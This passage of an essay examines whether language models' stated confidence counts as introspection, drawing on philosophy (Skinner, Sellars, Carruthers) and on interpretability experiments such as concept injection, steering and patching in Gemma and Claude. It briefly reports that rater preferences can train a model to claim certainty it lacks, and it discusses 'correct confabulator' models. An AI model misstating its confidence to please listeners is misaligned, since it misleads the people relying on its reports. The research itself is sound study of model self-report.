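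Skinner also considered statements of confidence. "I certainly will go" may describe something about the speaker's own behavior or the circumstances it depends on. Someone who says "The chances are I will go skiing" might be going by the weather, a free schedule and the arrangements already made, and a friend who knew all this could make the same prediction. Skinner (1989) later wrote that how likely we are to do something is largely beyond introspection, because it depends on past consequences that leave few observable traces. He regarded giving an answer as behavior with its own probability, so his doubt seems to extend to statements like "I'm 80% sure it's Canberra".

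### From explaining others to reporting oneself

Skinner explained how a word could become attached to a private event, but the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wanted to know how people could get the idea of such an event. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he offered an alternative to the tradition, going back to Descartes, which held that people know their own mental states before and better than anything else. He presented his alternative as a story, which he called a myth.

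The story begins with people who can describe public objects, explain behavior and discuss what their sentences mean, but have no words for thoughts or feelings. One of them, Jones, tries to explain why people behave intelligently even when they aren't speaking. He proposes that they engage in a kind of inner speech, which also leads to what they say aloud. He models it on spoken sentences, so it can be about things as sentences are, but he adds that it involves no hidden tongue and no sound. At this stage, people infer thoughts from what they can observe, just as they infer the molecules in a gas.

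Jones teaches his theory to the others. When Tom watches Dick and concludes "Dick is thinking that *p*", Dick can use the same evidence to conclude "I am thinking that *p*". Jones then applauds Dick for saying this when Dick's behavior strongly supports it, and frowns when it doesn't. Eventually Dick can describe his thoughts fairly reliably without observing his own behavior. Sellars wrote that the language of the theory "has gained a reporting role".

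Jones could introduce the idea of doubt in the same way. He might notice that some people hesitate, check a second source or refuse to bet, and propose that they are "unsure". He would then applaud Dick for saying "I'm unsure" when Dick is about to refuse a bet. The faithfulness reward used by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues resembles this, because disagreement among a model's repeated answers is behavioral evidence of its doubt. A reward based only on an answer key, by contrast, amounts to applauding "I'm unsure" whenever Dick is wrong, however confidently he behaves.

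Sellars concluded that people can learn from one another to talk about their thoughts, even though thoughts are private. The privacy isn't absolute, since behavior is still evidence of what someone is thinking. According to *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument*, Sellars needed only to offer a coherent alternative to the older view, not to show that people really acquired these concepts this way. Ausonio Marras objected that the imagined community is incoherent, while Roderick Chisholm and Timm Triplett thought it too implausible to take seriously. It is indeed hard to imagine people who discuss what their words mean but have no idea that anybody thinks. But for confidence reports, the important step in the story is the last one, in which feedback turns an inference about oneself into a direct report. That step could happen even if people had always had a concept of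 thought.

Sellars doesn't explain what makes the last step possible. He writes that it "now turns out" that Jones can train Dick in this way, and asks in passing whether it had to, which it presumably didn't. If Dick no longer observes his behavior, something else has to guide his words, and it's an empirical question whether a particular learner has anything suitable for this.

### What a speaker does when asked "Are you sure?"

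Skinner and Sellars describe how people learn to report their mental states. Philosophers disagree about what people do when they give such a report, and the answer affects what we should expect from a trained model.

On what philosophers call the transparency view, people answer questions about their own minds by thinking about the world. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argued that when asked whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things as if asked whether there will be one, rather than searching your mind for a belief. Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), turns this view into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. People who follow the rule have already concluded that *p*, so they do believe it. This is true even though the rule looks like a bad inference, since most facts about the world are no evidence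 of what anyone believes.

For confidence, this means considering how likely it is that Canberra is Australia's capital and giving the result as your own confidence. A model could do this without any special ability to observe its hidden states, because it would only have to weigh the question and base its figure on the result. If so, training a model to judge its answers well might also train it to know its own opinions.

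However, considering a question again can change how confident the speaker is. Someone who hesitantly guessed "Canberra" may remember a news report from Parliament House when asked about that answer, and become certain. "I'm certain" is then true, but it doesn't describe the state that produced the answer.

The transparency view also makes it harder to dismiss the speaker who says "80%" because answers about such capitals are right four times in five. This speaker has considered the world too. If the 80% also guides the speaker's bets and whether they look up the answer, then they are 80% confident and the report is true. If the figure affects only what they say, they may have no such confidence to report. Even when the report is true, it expresses an opinion based on the general record, and the speaker's inclination to answer "Sydney" plays no part in that opinion.

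Peter Carruthers, in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), argues that people have no direct access to their own judgments and instead interpret themselves with the same ability they use to interpret others. They have more evidence about themselves, including their feelings, mental images and inner speech. Someone might conclude "I'm not sure" from a feeling of unease or from silently asking "Or was it Sydney?"

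A model can interpret its own text in the same way. If it infers doubt from its own phrase "I believe the answer is 4", it does no more than any reader could. If it can also interpret something in its hidden states that the text doesn't reveal, it has evidence that readers lack, much as a person's feelings give them evidence that observers lack. But if Carruthers is right, neither people nor models introspect their judgments directly, regardless of who taught them the words for reporting them.

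Expressivists think "I'm sure" expresses a state without describing it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that when children learn to talk about pain, the words take the place of crying. Similarly, "I'm sure" might express certainty as a firm tone of voice does. On the simplest version of this view, a confidence report isn't introspective even in people, because it doesn't describe anything.

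The cause of the report still matters to an expressivist. A cry expresses pain if pain causes it, but an actor's cry on stage has a different cause and doesn't express pain. Likewise, if a model hedges only because listeners are wary of the topic, the hedge doesn't express the model's doubt. Dorit Bar-On's *Speaking My Mind* (2004) defends a version of expressivism in which statements about one's own mind express a state and also say something true or false about the speaker. This version suits "I'm 80% sure" better than the simple one does, since it's hard to think of a cry that this statement could replace.

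### The parity reply

People who think that social training rules out introspection in models have to explain why it doesn't do so in people. We can set out this parity reply as follows:

1. People learn to report their confidence from listeners.
2. Some of people's confidence reports are introspective.
3. Learning a confidence report from listeners therefore doesn't stop it from being introspective.
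4. So the fact that a model learned its confidence reports from listeners doesn't show that they aren't introspective.

If social shaping stopped models' reports from being introspective, it would do the same to people's reports. Skinner went further and called being conscious, in the sense of reacting to one's own behavior, "a social product". He hypothesized that a person's behavior becomes important to that person only because it is important to others. If he was right and social origins ruled out introspection, nobody could introspect.

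A critic could reject the second premise, as Carruthers or a simple expressivist might, but would then be saying that people don't introspect their confidence either. The objection to models would no longer be about how they learned their reports.

The parity reply therefore defeats the argument from origin, but it doesn't establish that any model's report has an internal cause, because a report that could be introspective may still not be. For example, two pupils may learn from the same teacher to answer "56" when asked for seven times eight. The teacher approves of both, although one recites the answer and the other adds up sevens. The experiments on human brains don't show what causes a model's reports either.

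The critic can also fall back on the narrower claim that listeners can teach people a word for doubt because people already have doubts that guide what they do, while a model may have nothing comparable for the word to refer to. The critic would then be objecting to what models lack when they learn, rather than to their learning from other people.

### Learning about confidence from other people's text

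Children and animals can use signals of doubt without having words for them. A parent can therefore teach "I'm not sure" when a child hesitates or has a searching look, just as a parent can teach "toothache" when a child holds their jaw. The signal of doubt already affects the child's behavior, so the child only has to learn to put it into words.

Language models first learn to talk about confidence by predicting what people wrote. Suppose 100 people on a travel forum say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and 30 of them add "but I'm not sure". If a model knows nothing else about the next person who says "Canberra", it should assign a 30% chance that they will add those words. This is the best prediction whether the model itself always gets the capital right or only half the time.

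Information about the writer would improve the prediction. The model should predict less hedging from a geography teacher than from someone who has just asked whether Australia is in Europe. Its own uncertainty could mislead it, because a historian may state a date with complete confidence when the model can't determine whether it's right. In this training, "I" also refers to whoever wrote the text, so even a model that could detect its own uncertainty would have no particular reason to connect it with sentences that begin "I'm not sure".

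This is a good reason to expect little introspection from text prediction alone, but it doesn't rule introspection out. Models and people often find the same things difficult, so a model's own difficulty with a question might help it predict whether a writer will hedge. How much it helps depends on what the text already reveals about the writer and the question.

Text prediction also gives a model something like a signal of doubt, because the model has to spread probability over the possible next words. But the spread partly reflects other people's mistakes. If a fifth of writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", the best prediction gives "Sydney" a probability of 20%, even if the model's hidden states contain ample information that those writers are wrong.

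Learning about other people first doesn't necessarily stop a report from being introspective. Dick learned to apply Jones's theory to other people before Jones trained him to report on himself. A model that can predict when a nervous tourist will hedge has learned something like Jones's theory of doubt, but it hasn't had feedback on what it says about itself.

Later training can provide this feedback. In the method of Damani and colleagues, for example, the reward depends on whether the model's own answer is right, so the model no longer predicts how sure a stranger will sound and has a reason to use its own uncertainty. The Llama models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained apparently learned from Mistral's answers instead, so they were more like Tom, who watches Dick, than like Dick himself.

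Even with this feedback, a model may learn to base its confidence reports on the topic instead. Its trainers also see fewer outward signs of doubt than parents do. A model computes each token with the same series of layers, so it can't pause over a single word as a child can, although it may write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Trainers can get some of the missing evidence by asking the same question repeatedly, but a reward based only on correctness doesn't use it.

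Feedback can also weaken the connection between words and what they describe. Skinner discussed an experiment by Greenspoon in which the experimenter smiled or nodded whenever a person used a plural noun, and the person began to use more of them. Similarly, if the people who rate a model's responses prefer confident ones, the model may learn to say "I'm sure" more often without any change in its internal uncertainty. The disanalogies therefore give us reason to expect different kinds of training to have different results, but they don't show that a trained model can't introspect.

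### Is the report about the speaker or the answer?

A critic can accept all this and still object that a confidence report isn't about the speaker. Training favors the report because it tells listeners whether to rely on an answer, and someone who asks for the capital of Australia wants to know about Australia. Similarly, a smoke alarm's sound depends on the state of its sensor, but nobody would say the alarm introspects, because its purpose is to tell people about smoke.

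Some of Skinner's observations about language support this objection. He noted that phrases indicating how strongly a speaker is inclined to say something can come to indicate how probable an event is. He also compared "I hesitate to say he is a liar" with the statement that someone said "He is a liar" with hesitation. The first changes how the listener takes the accusation, while the second describes the behavior of the person who made it. "I'm 80% sure it's Canberra" looks more like the first, because the opening words indicate how much the listener should rely on the rest.

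The reply is that a report can inform listeners about the world and also describe the speaker's state of mind. Skinner himself pointed out that hearing someone say "wolf" is of little use if you know nothing else, because the speaker might be calling for help, describing an animal at the zoo or reading a sign. The word becomes more useful when you know what led the speaker to say it. In the same way, "I'm 80% sure" can help a listener judge a claim about Canberra by telling them how much the speaker doubts it. A witness who says "I saw his face clearly" is describing her own experience, which matters to a court because it helps show whether she identified the right man.

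Training a report to help listeners may therefore favor describing the speaker's state when that state is a good guide to the answer, but not when it is a poor one. For example, the earlier model that kept answering "Sydney" would have helped its listener more by reporting 20% confidence than by describing how consistently it gave that answer.

Many smoke alarms also chirp when the battery is low. The chirp is useful to the household because it indicates the alarm's own condition, so a signal can exist for the benefit of listeners and still be about the thing that produces it. But few people would call the chirp introspection. Anyone who thinks a trained confidence report can be introspective still has to say what such a report needs that the chirp lacks.

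## Which causal facts would make a confidence report introspective?

A smoke alarm's low-battery chirp is accurate and depends on the state of the battery. If the chirp doesn't count as introspection, a confidence report needs more than accuracy and dependence on the speaker's state to be introspective. Researchers have proposed several further conditions. Most proposals still require that the report depend on the speaker's state, which is hard to establish because the two can change together even when the report doesn't depend on the state.

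### How a doubt and a report can change together

Suppose a model reports lower confidence whenever "Sydney" competes more strongly with "Canberra" in its hidden states. Any of these causal structures could produce the pattern:

- Doubt → report. The competition from "Sydney" lowers the figure.
- Doubt ← training or question → report. Something earlier produces the competition and, separately, the lower figure.
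- Doubt ← intervention → report. A researcher changes the competition, and the same action changes the figure by a route around it.

Removing the competition from "Sydney" will raise the reported confidence if that competition was lowering it, but not if the question causes the competition and separately triggers a learned "80%".

A common cause can also lie inside the model, in which case it matters what the report describes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for fictional characters, such as a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had randomly generated preferences about five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data contained only choices, so the model was never trained to report these preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state them as numbers.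 Early in training, the preferences inferred from the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned ones but only at about 0.25 with the reported ones. Later these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

The same training had produced both the choices and the reports, so the model might have learned each separately. To check, the researchers measured which trained components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These overlapped more in 32 accurate reporters than in 32 inaccurate ones, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08. The researchers treat a shared immediate cause as evidence of grounding. This makes sense if the report describes that cause, as when an internal preference for cheap machines leads to both the choice and the statement "price matters most". Similarly, competition from "Sydney" could cause both a hesitant answer and a low confidence figure. The figure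 would then be grounded in the competition but not in the hesitation. Some accurate reporters showed little overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model could be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't depend on what they describe.

### Causal bypassing

Changing a state to see whether a report changes can't by itself show that the state causes the report, because of causal bypassing. In causal bypassing, an intervention changes both the state and the report, but the report doesn't change because of the state. For example, a researcher might add "Many people say Sydney" to the prompt. "Sydney" then competes more strongly as an answer, and the model lowers its reported confidence from 80% to 60%. But anyone who read the added sentence might lower their estimate too, so the model may have responded to the sentence rather than to the competition.

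Fine-tuning has the same weakness. A model trained on many cautious choices may become cautious and separately learn to call itself cautious. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) calls this a parallel structure that happens to coincide with the state, rather than one that processes it.

Researchers can avoid adding text by altering the hidden states directly, but this may have side effects. A change meant to increase the model's doubt could also make it more likely to output "unsure" or a small number regardless of how much doubt it has. To rule this out completely, researchers would need to alter the doubt without directly altering anything else. Present methods aren't that precise, so researchers have to argue in each case that it's implausible that the change affected the report other than through the doubt.

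### Does concept injection avoid a bypass?

One experiment seems well placed to avoid this problem. Lindsey recorded the hidden states of Claude models when a prompt asked them to talk about a particular word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the concept. Lindsey then told a model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its hidden states as it answered, a technique called concept injection.

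At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success if the model said that it detected a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

Naming the concept is weak evidence, because a vector for "ocean" makes words about the ocean more likely anyway. The model's "yes" is more interesting, because the vector has nothing to do with injections and shouldn't directly cause the model to report one. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking the model unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, and it didn't say yes more often.

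However, models can plan ahead. If the vector gives a model a tendency to bring up the ocean, the model may say "Yes, I detect a thought" because that answer makes the ocean easier to bring up. The "yes" would then not be a report of the tendency. The unrelated questions don't rule out this explanation, since answering "yes" to them wouldn't make it easier to bring up the ocean than answering "no".

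Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could now mention the ocean after either answer, yet the detection rate was 18% over 50 trials, close to the original rate. This makes the planning explanation less likely, though "yes" may still have been the easier way to lead into the ocean. A stricter version would tell the model that any injected thought will be about mountains and then inject the concept of the ocean. If the model merely tended to bring up the ocean, "no" would be the more natural answer.

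The design also doesn't transfer easily to confidence. It works because the model is asked whether someone has injected a thought, which the vector doesn't represent. A vector for doubt represents what a confidence report describes, so it could easily push the model toward doubtful words.

### A causal link that runs through the text

Comșa and Shanahan set the least demanding condition. They count an accurate report as introspective if it is only causally linked to the internal state it describes. Their main example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most probable token, and at a high one it often picks others.

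Comșa and Shanahan asked a Gemini model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether the model's temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and concluded that its temperature was low. At a high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and concluded that its temperature was high. The temperature affected the sentence's style, and the model based its report on reasoning about that style. They count this as a minimal case of introspection.

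They suggest that a model could assess its uncertainty in a similar way, by generating several answers and comparing them. If it answered "Canberra" eight times and "Sydney" twice, and then reported 80% confidence in "Canberra", it would be introspecting in their sense, but anyone who saw the ten answers could have reported the same figure.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* illustrates this objection with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person's report that they have a fever would be accurate and causally linked to the fever, but few people would call it introspection.

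The same paper found that the temperature reports were unreliable. After writing a sentence meant to be "crazy", four GPT and Gemini models nearly always said their temperature was high, whatever it really was. After writing a factual sentence, they nearly always said it was low. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models', and no better than chance. Many such reports therefore fail even Comșa and Shanahan's condition, which also requires accuracy.

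### An internal route and a representation of doubt

Lindsey sets four conditions. Three of them are that the model's description of its state must be accurate, grounded and internal. A description is grounded if it would change accordingly if the state were different. It is internal if the state influences it directly, and not only through text the model has already written. The requirement that it be internal excludes the temperature case, in which the model judged its own sentence.

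Lastly, the description must come from a metacognitive representation, an internal representation of the state as one's own. Lindsey gives the example of a model that is asked what it's thinking about while researchers stimulate it to say "love". It may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation, without representing its own state at all. Likewise, a doubt that only makes the word "perhaps" more likely wouldn't be enough. The model would have to represent itself as being in doubt before it said so.

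Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't show such a representation directly. The question about injected thoughts provides indirect evidence, because an inclination to say "ocean" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) offer another explanation in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. A model might have a general ability to notice that something is odd, whether in its hidden states or in the prompt. To test this, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the hidden states alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

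When the only options were a hidden intervention or none, Llama-3.1-70B detected changes to its hidden states with few false alarms. But it also classified gaslight prompts as hidden interventions, which isn't surprising because the right answer, manipulation of the text, wasn't yet an option. Even when the researchers added it, Llama scored close to chance and mostly chose the hidden intervention. Gemma-3-27B also did well with two options, but with three it mostly chose the answer that nothing had happened.

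These results show that detecting an intervention doesn't require knowing where it took place. What they show about introspection is less clear, because a person can notice feeling strange without knowing whether a drug or something they read caused it. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, because researchers outside Anthropic can't alter those models' hidden states.

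*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that detecting an anomalous internal change is also introspective if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't simply translate the change into words. In the experiment, a prompt contained ten labeled tokens, and the researchers injected a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position or say "none", and only its first token counted, so it couldn't draw on its own earlier output. Three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of the injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The researchers had chosen concepts that worked well, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for other concepts.

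When the concept words themselves appeared in the prompt and nothing was injected, the models rarely named the right position, so an odd word in the text didn't have the same effect as an injection. But an unexpected word is a milder anomaly than telling a model that it is obsessed, so the experiment addresses only part of the objection.

### An advantage over outsiders

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* requires that a model learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could, using the same amount of computation or less. For example, a model would have privileged access if it could report in one attempt how consistent its answers are, as accurately as someone who asked it the same question 20 times, and if no such outsider could match that accuracy without using more computation than the model. The model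 would therefore have to be more accurate than an outsider who guessed from the topic.

Researchers can easily overlook what an outsider could learn from the input. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups according to a Llama model's hidden states. After seeing some sentences with their group labels, the model predicted the labels of new ones well. But the sentences described right and wrong actions, and the groups reflected this difference, so the model could have predicted the labels by judging the actions. Its success therefore doesn't show that it could monitor its hidden states.

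Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before they picked out the direction in the hidden states that defined the groups, so the groups no longer reflected the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. This result removes the evidence for privileged access in that experiment. But there is no reason for a model to monitor an arbitrary direction in its hidden states, whereas a signal of doubt is useful because it is not arbitrary.

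Privileged access also depends on what the outsider knows. The earlier speaker who noticed whether a date came to mind had no advantage over a friend who knew which events were famous. If the friend forgot this, the speaker would gain privileged access without changing. So an advantage over outsiders is evidence about what causes a report, but it is not itself a fact about the cause. The same is true of the advantage researchers looked for by having other models predict a model's correctness.

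Singh and colleagues accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection but deny that it's sufficient. When a language model classifies a film review as positive, it uses its own representation of the review, but nobody thinks it is introspecting.

### A separate process that monitors the answer

Singh and colleagues therefore require a second-order process, a computation whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. For confidence, one process would produce "Canberra" and another would assess how well the first had worked. They expect the two to rely on separable circuits and to fail in different ways. A failure in the answering process makes the answer wrong, while a failure in the monitoring process can give a right answer the wrong confidence. This fits the experiment in which magnetic pulses made people's confidence less informative without changing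 their accuracy.

They argue that behavior alone can't show that such a process exists, because a model could give the same reports with or without one. Researchers would have to look inside the model, and even then the evidence may be hard to interpret. Each layer of a language model takes the results of earlier layers as its input, so in a loose sense nearly all of its computation is about other computation. The requirement therefore excludes something only if researchers can distinguish an input that represents a computation from one that is merely the result of a computation.

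Geiping leaves this requirement out because a second-order circuit is so hard to tell from a parallel one. Geiping's conditions are for a trained ability to report internal states. The paper calls this ability proprioception, after the sense of the body's position, and distinguishes it from introspection. The state must exist independently of the report, and a researcher with full access to the model must be able to check it. Nobody should be able to read the state directly from the model's text. When the state changes naturally, the report must change even if the text stays the same.

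Much of this can be tested, but the conditions don't fit most confidence training. Geiping points out that such training usually rewards reports for matching the correctness of answers, which an outsider can observe, and lists Damani and colleagues' method as an example.

### Whose doubt is it?

The philosophy paper *Missing the Subject* objects that language models use the wrong kind of information for introspection. If you feel unsure, you can't be right that somebody is unsure but wrong that it's you. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence it wrote about elephants lacks this immunity, because the sentence would support the same conclusion about any model that wrote it. Similarly, a model that reads its answer "Canberra" and judges that the answer is probably right could judge a stranger's answer the same way.

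This objection would also exclude many human confidence reports. On the transparency view, a person asked "Are you sure?" thinks again about Australia, and those thoughts apply equally to a friend's answer. Immunity isn't sufficient for introspection either. Geiping notes that philosophers also ascribe it to proprioception, since people who feel that an arm is bent don't have to work out whose arm it is. But the objection does identify a difference between assessing an answer and detecting how one arrived at it, which experiments can look for.

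*Missing the Subject* also argues that current models have no persistent subject that could have mental states. If that's correct, no finding about the causes of a confidence report could show that the model introspects.

### Four speakers who all say "80%"

Suppose four models each answer "Canberra, I'm 80% sure", and all of them are well calibrated.

- The topic reporter says "80%" about every capital that isn't its country's largest city.
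- The rehearsed reporter learned from texts whose writers contradicted one another about capitals and often hedged. The contradictions made "Sydney" compete with "Canberra", and the hedges taught the model to say "80%".
- The answer checker reads "Canberra" and assesses how well it fits what the model knows, as it would for anyone's answer.
- The self-monitor detects how strongly "Sydney" competed while it was choosing its own answer, and bases its figure on that.

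The table applies the conditions to these models, taking the competition from "Sydney" during answering as the state that the report should describe.

| Condition | Topic reporter | Rehearsed reporter | Answer checker | Self-monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, with a causal link from the state | No | No | No, only from its later assessment | Yes |
| Also internal, with a representation of the doubt | No | No | No | Yes, if it represents the competition as its own doubt |
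| More reliable than an equally cheap outsider | No | Possibly | Depends on what the outsider knows | Only if public features don't reveal the doubt |
| Separate second-order process | No | No | No | Yes |
| Information that applies only to itself | No | No | No | Yes, in normal operation |

The rehearsed reporter's doubt doesn't cause its report, but the reporter may still have an advantage over outsiders, because its learned hedges could match its weak spots better than an outsider's quick guess would. A model can therefore meet the condition about outsiders without meeting the apparently weaker one about causes, so the conditions aren't strictly ordered by strength.

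Geiping warns that training can encourage this kind of report. If the training labels describe an outdated version of the model, they no longer match its present states, so the model can only learn to predict them from clues in the text. The Llama models that learned from Mistral's answers were in a similar position.

The answer checker is harder to classify. Its report fails as a description of the doubt during answering, but "I'm 80% sure" could also describe the model's present opinion of the answer. That opinion is an internal state that carries information about whether "Canberra" is right and causes the report, so on that reading the report would meet the causal condition. It would also have an internal route if the model formed the opinion in its hidden states. The model still wouldn't have to represent the opinion as its own, and it would use the same process to assess a stranger's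 answer.

### A sequence of tests

Researchers can tell these models apart by changing one thing at a time.

1. Hold the question and the answer text fixed. Any remaining difference between reports can't come from the topic or the wording. Geiping trained models to name the "expert", one of many subnetworks, that the model had ranked highest for a given token. When two experts were nearly tied, rounding differences between runs could change which one came first, although the text was the same. The trained models usually named one of the two, but could only guess which had come first. They had learned a lot about the selection without detecting its smallest changes.

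2. Change the internal signal. Researchers could make "Sydney" compete more strongly in some runs and less strongly in others. The topic reporter and the rehearsed reporter would keep saying "80%". Random changes of the same size should have little effect, or the report may depend on the disturbance itself. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, random vectors left the models' accuracy below chance.

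3. Check that the report moves and accuracy doesn't. The correctness of a fixed answer can't change, so this requires fresh answers under the same intervention. If the model now gets more capitals wrong, the researchers may have damaged its knowledge, and a lower figure could be an accurate response to the damage. They should also ask for unrelated numbers, such as the length of a river. If those fall too, the intervention probably favors small numbers.

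4. Block the suspected route. Researchers change the signal again but restore the components that seem to carry it to the report. If the report still moves, the effect must have another route, which may be a bypass. Zou and colleagues did something similar with attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They set 32 heads to the values these had in a run without an injection, and the models reported positions less often. This continued even when other heads, which help select the position, kept their values from an injected run. For confidence, researchers would also have to check that the model could still change its figure for other reasons, since blocking every report would prove little.

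5. Substitute another speaker's answer. The answer checker should treat a friend's "Canberra" like its own. Researchers can attribute the same answer to the model in one conversation and to a friend in another, and alter the signal just before the answer in both. If the figure moves only for the model's own answer, the model isn't just assessing whatever it reads. Typing "Canberra" into the model's own response isn't enough, because the model then computes the same hidden states as if it had produced the word. An answer that the model wouldn't have given is more revealing. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's response where it didn't belong, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states before that word, the model accepted it as intended. This suggests that the model compared the word with its earlier states.

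6. Change the listener while the signal stays fixed. The model could give its figure to a friend doing a crossword and to one ordering an engraved trophy. If only the listener affects the figure, it is purely a social signal. If the signal still affects it for both friends, the model may be adjusting an internal estimate to suit them, as people seemed to do with different partners. Researchers also have to measure the signal again for each listener. If it changes with the listener, they may have altered how bold the model sounds and not how much it doubts.

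If a model passed all six tests, its confidence report would depend on its own answering process, but the model might still not represent the doubt as its own. The tests also wouldn't show what training the model to inform listeners had contributed. To find that out, researchers would have to run the same tests before and after that training.

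## What do experiments on language models show about the causes of their confidence reports?

Researchers have run some of these tests, mostly on open models, whose hidden states anyone can alter. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports the most thorough set, which Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Google had fine-tuned this version as an assistant, which may have affected how confident it sounds. But Google isn't known to have rewarded it for telling listeners how likely its answers were to be right.

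### Where Gemma forms its confidence

The researchers had Gemma answer trivia questions. Then, in a new prompt, they showed it each question with the answer it had given and asked how likely that answer was to be right. Gemma had to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing out any reasoning. It had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its labels separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

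Gemma might compute its confidence only when it produces a label, by going back over the question and answer, or it might assess the answer as soon as it is complete and store the result. To test this, the researchers examined the hidden state at the line break between the answer and the request for a label. A language model's hidden state at one token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the state at the line break could not depend on the request.

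They began with steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to push the output in a chosen direction. To make the vector, they averaged the hidden states at the line break for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it had rated "No chance". They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly. Adding this vector on other questions raised the reported confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering also worked at the last token of the prompt, just before the label, but the effect there peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

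Next, the researchers disrupted the answer by replacing its tokens with averages from other trials, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original hidden state at the line break alone, a technique called patching. In layer 25, this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, even though the answer remained disrupted. Restoring the hidden state at the next token recovered none of it.

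The researchers also swapped hidden states between questions. Suppose Gemma reports high confidence in the answer "Canberra" but low confidence in its date for an obscure battle. If the line-break state from the battle question replaces the one that follows "Canberra", Gemma's confidence in "Canberra" should fall. Such swaps did lower confidence, and the reverse swaps raised it, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence didn't have these effects.

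Finally, they blocked the connections that carry information from one token to another. Cutting the last token off from the line break changed about 21% of the reports, compared with about 10% for cutting it off from the token after the line break. Cutting it off from the question and the answer also changed only about 10%, so Gemma doesn't seem to reassess the answer just before reporting its confidence. In earlier layers, cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20% of the reports. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the report.

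The 21% comes from a shortened prompt. With the full prompt, blocking the same connection had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information instead passed through the more than a hundred tokens of instructions in between. Consistent with this, hiding the line break from all later tokens changed 20% of the reports even with the full prompt.

Several different interventions thus point to the same place, and their effects were mostly absent one token later. This is good evidence that Gemma's confidence reports have an internal cause. The results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In Magistral, however, wiping out the state at the line break didn't disrupt the reports. Information about confidence had also built up over the written reasoning, and the model could apparently get it from there.

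### An assessment of the answer

Gemma's confidence reports are more than a readout of the probabilities with which it chose the words of its answer. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The hidden state at the line break explained a further 38% in layer 40, where this figure was highest.

But the 38% is a share of the variance in the reports, not in accuracy. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71), so whatever else goes into the report hasn't made it a better guide to accuracy than that average. Layer 40 also comes after layers 30 to 36, where blocking the route to the report had its largest effect, so part of what the probe found at layer 40 may arrive too late to influence the report.

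Gemma computes its probabilities for the first word of the answer from the hidden state at the colon just before it, so any competition between "Canberra" and "Sydney" should show up there. Steering, patching and averaging at the colon had no effect on confidence. In a separate analysis, a probe could explain about 20% of the variance in confidence from the colon and about 75% from the line break. The confidence report seems to depend on how good the answer looks once it is written, and hardly at all on how difficult it was to choose. Of the four speakers described earlier, Gemma most resembles the answer checker.

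That comparison is an inference, because the experiments weren't designed to separate those speakers. The researchers supplied the answer in the prompt. They argue that this makes no difference, since a model computes the same hidden state for the same text whether it generated the text or read it. This is correct, but it also means that the state can't show whether Gemma chose the answer. Only the prompt indicated that the answer was Gemma's own. The text before the answer had also changed, because the original prompt gave the confidence instructions first. Gemma's confidence ratings under the two prompts correlated at 0.63, so the assessment was fairly stable but not identical.

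The experiments also don't rule out that Gemma's confidence reports depend on public features of the question and answer. A line-break state taken from the battle question may lower confidence because it represents doubt, or because it represents an obscure battle and Gemma has learned to report lower confidence about those. The researchers matched the swapped trials for length but don't report matching them for topic. The weak signal before the answer suggests that the reports don't depend on the question alone, but a well-informed reader could also judge how well the answer fits the question.

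### Two senses of "second-order"

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which confidence and the answer depend on at least partly separate signals. The null results at the colon token support this conclusion.

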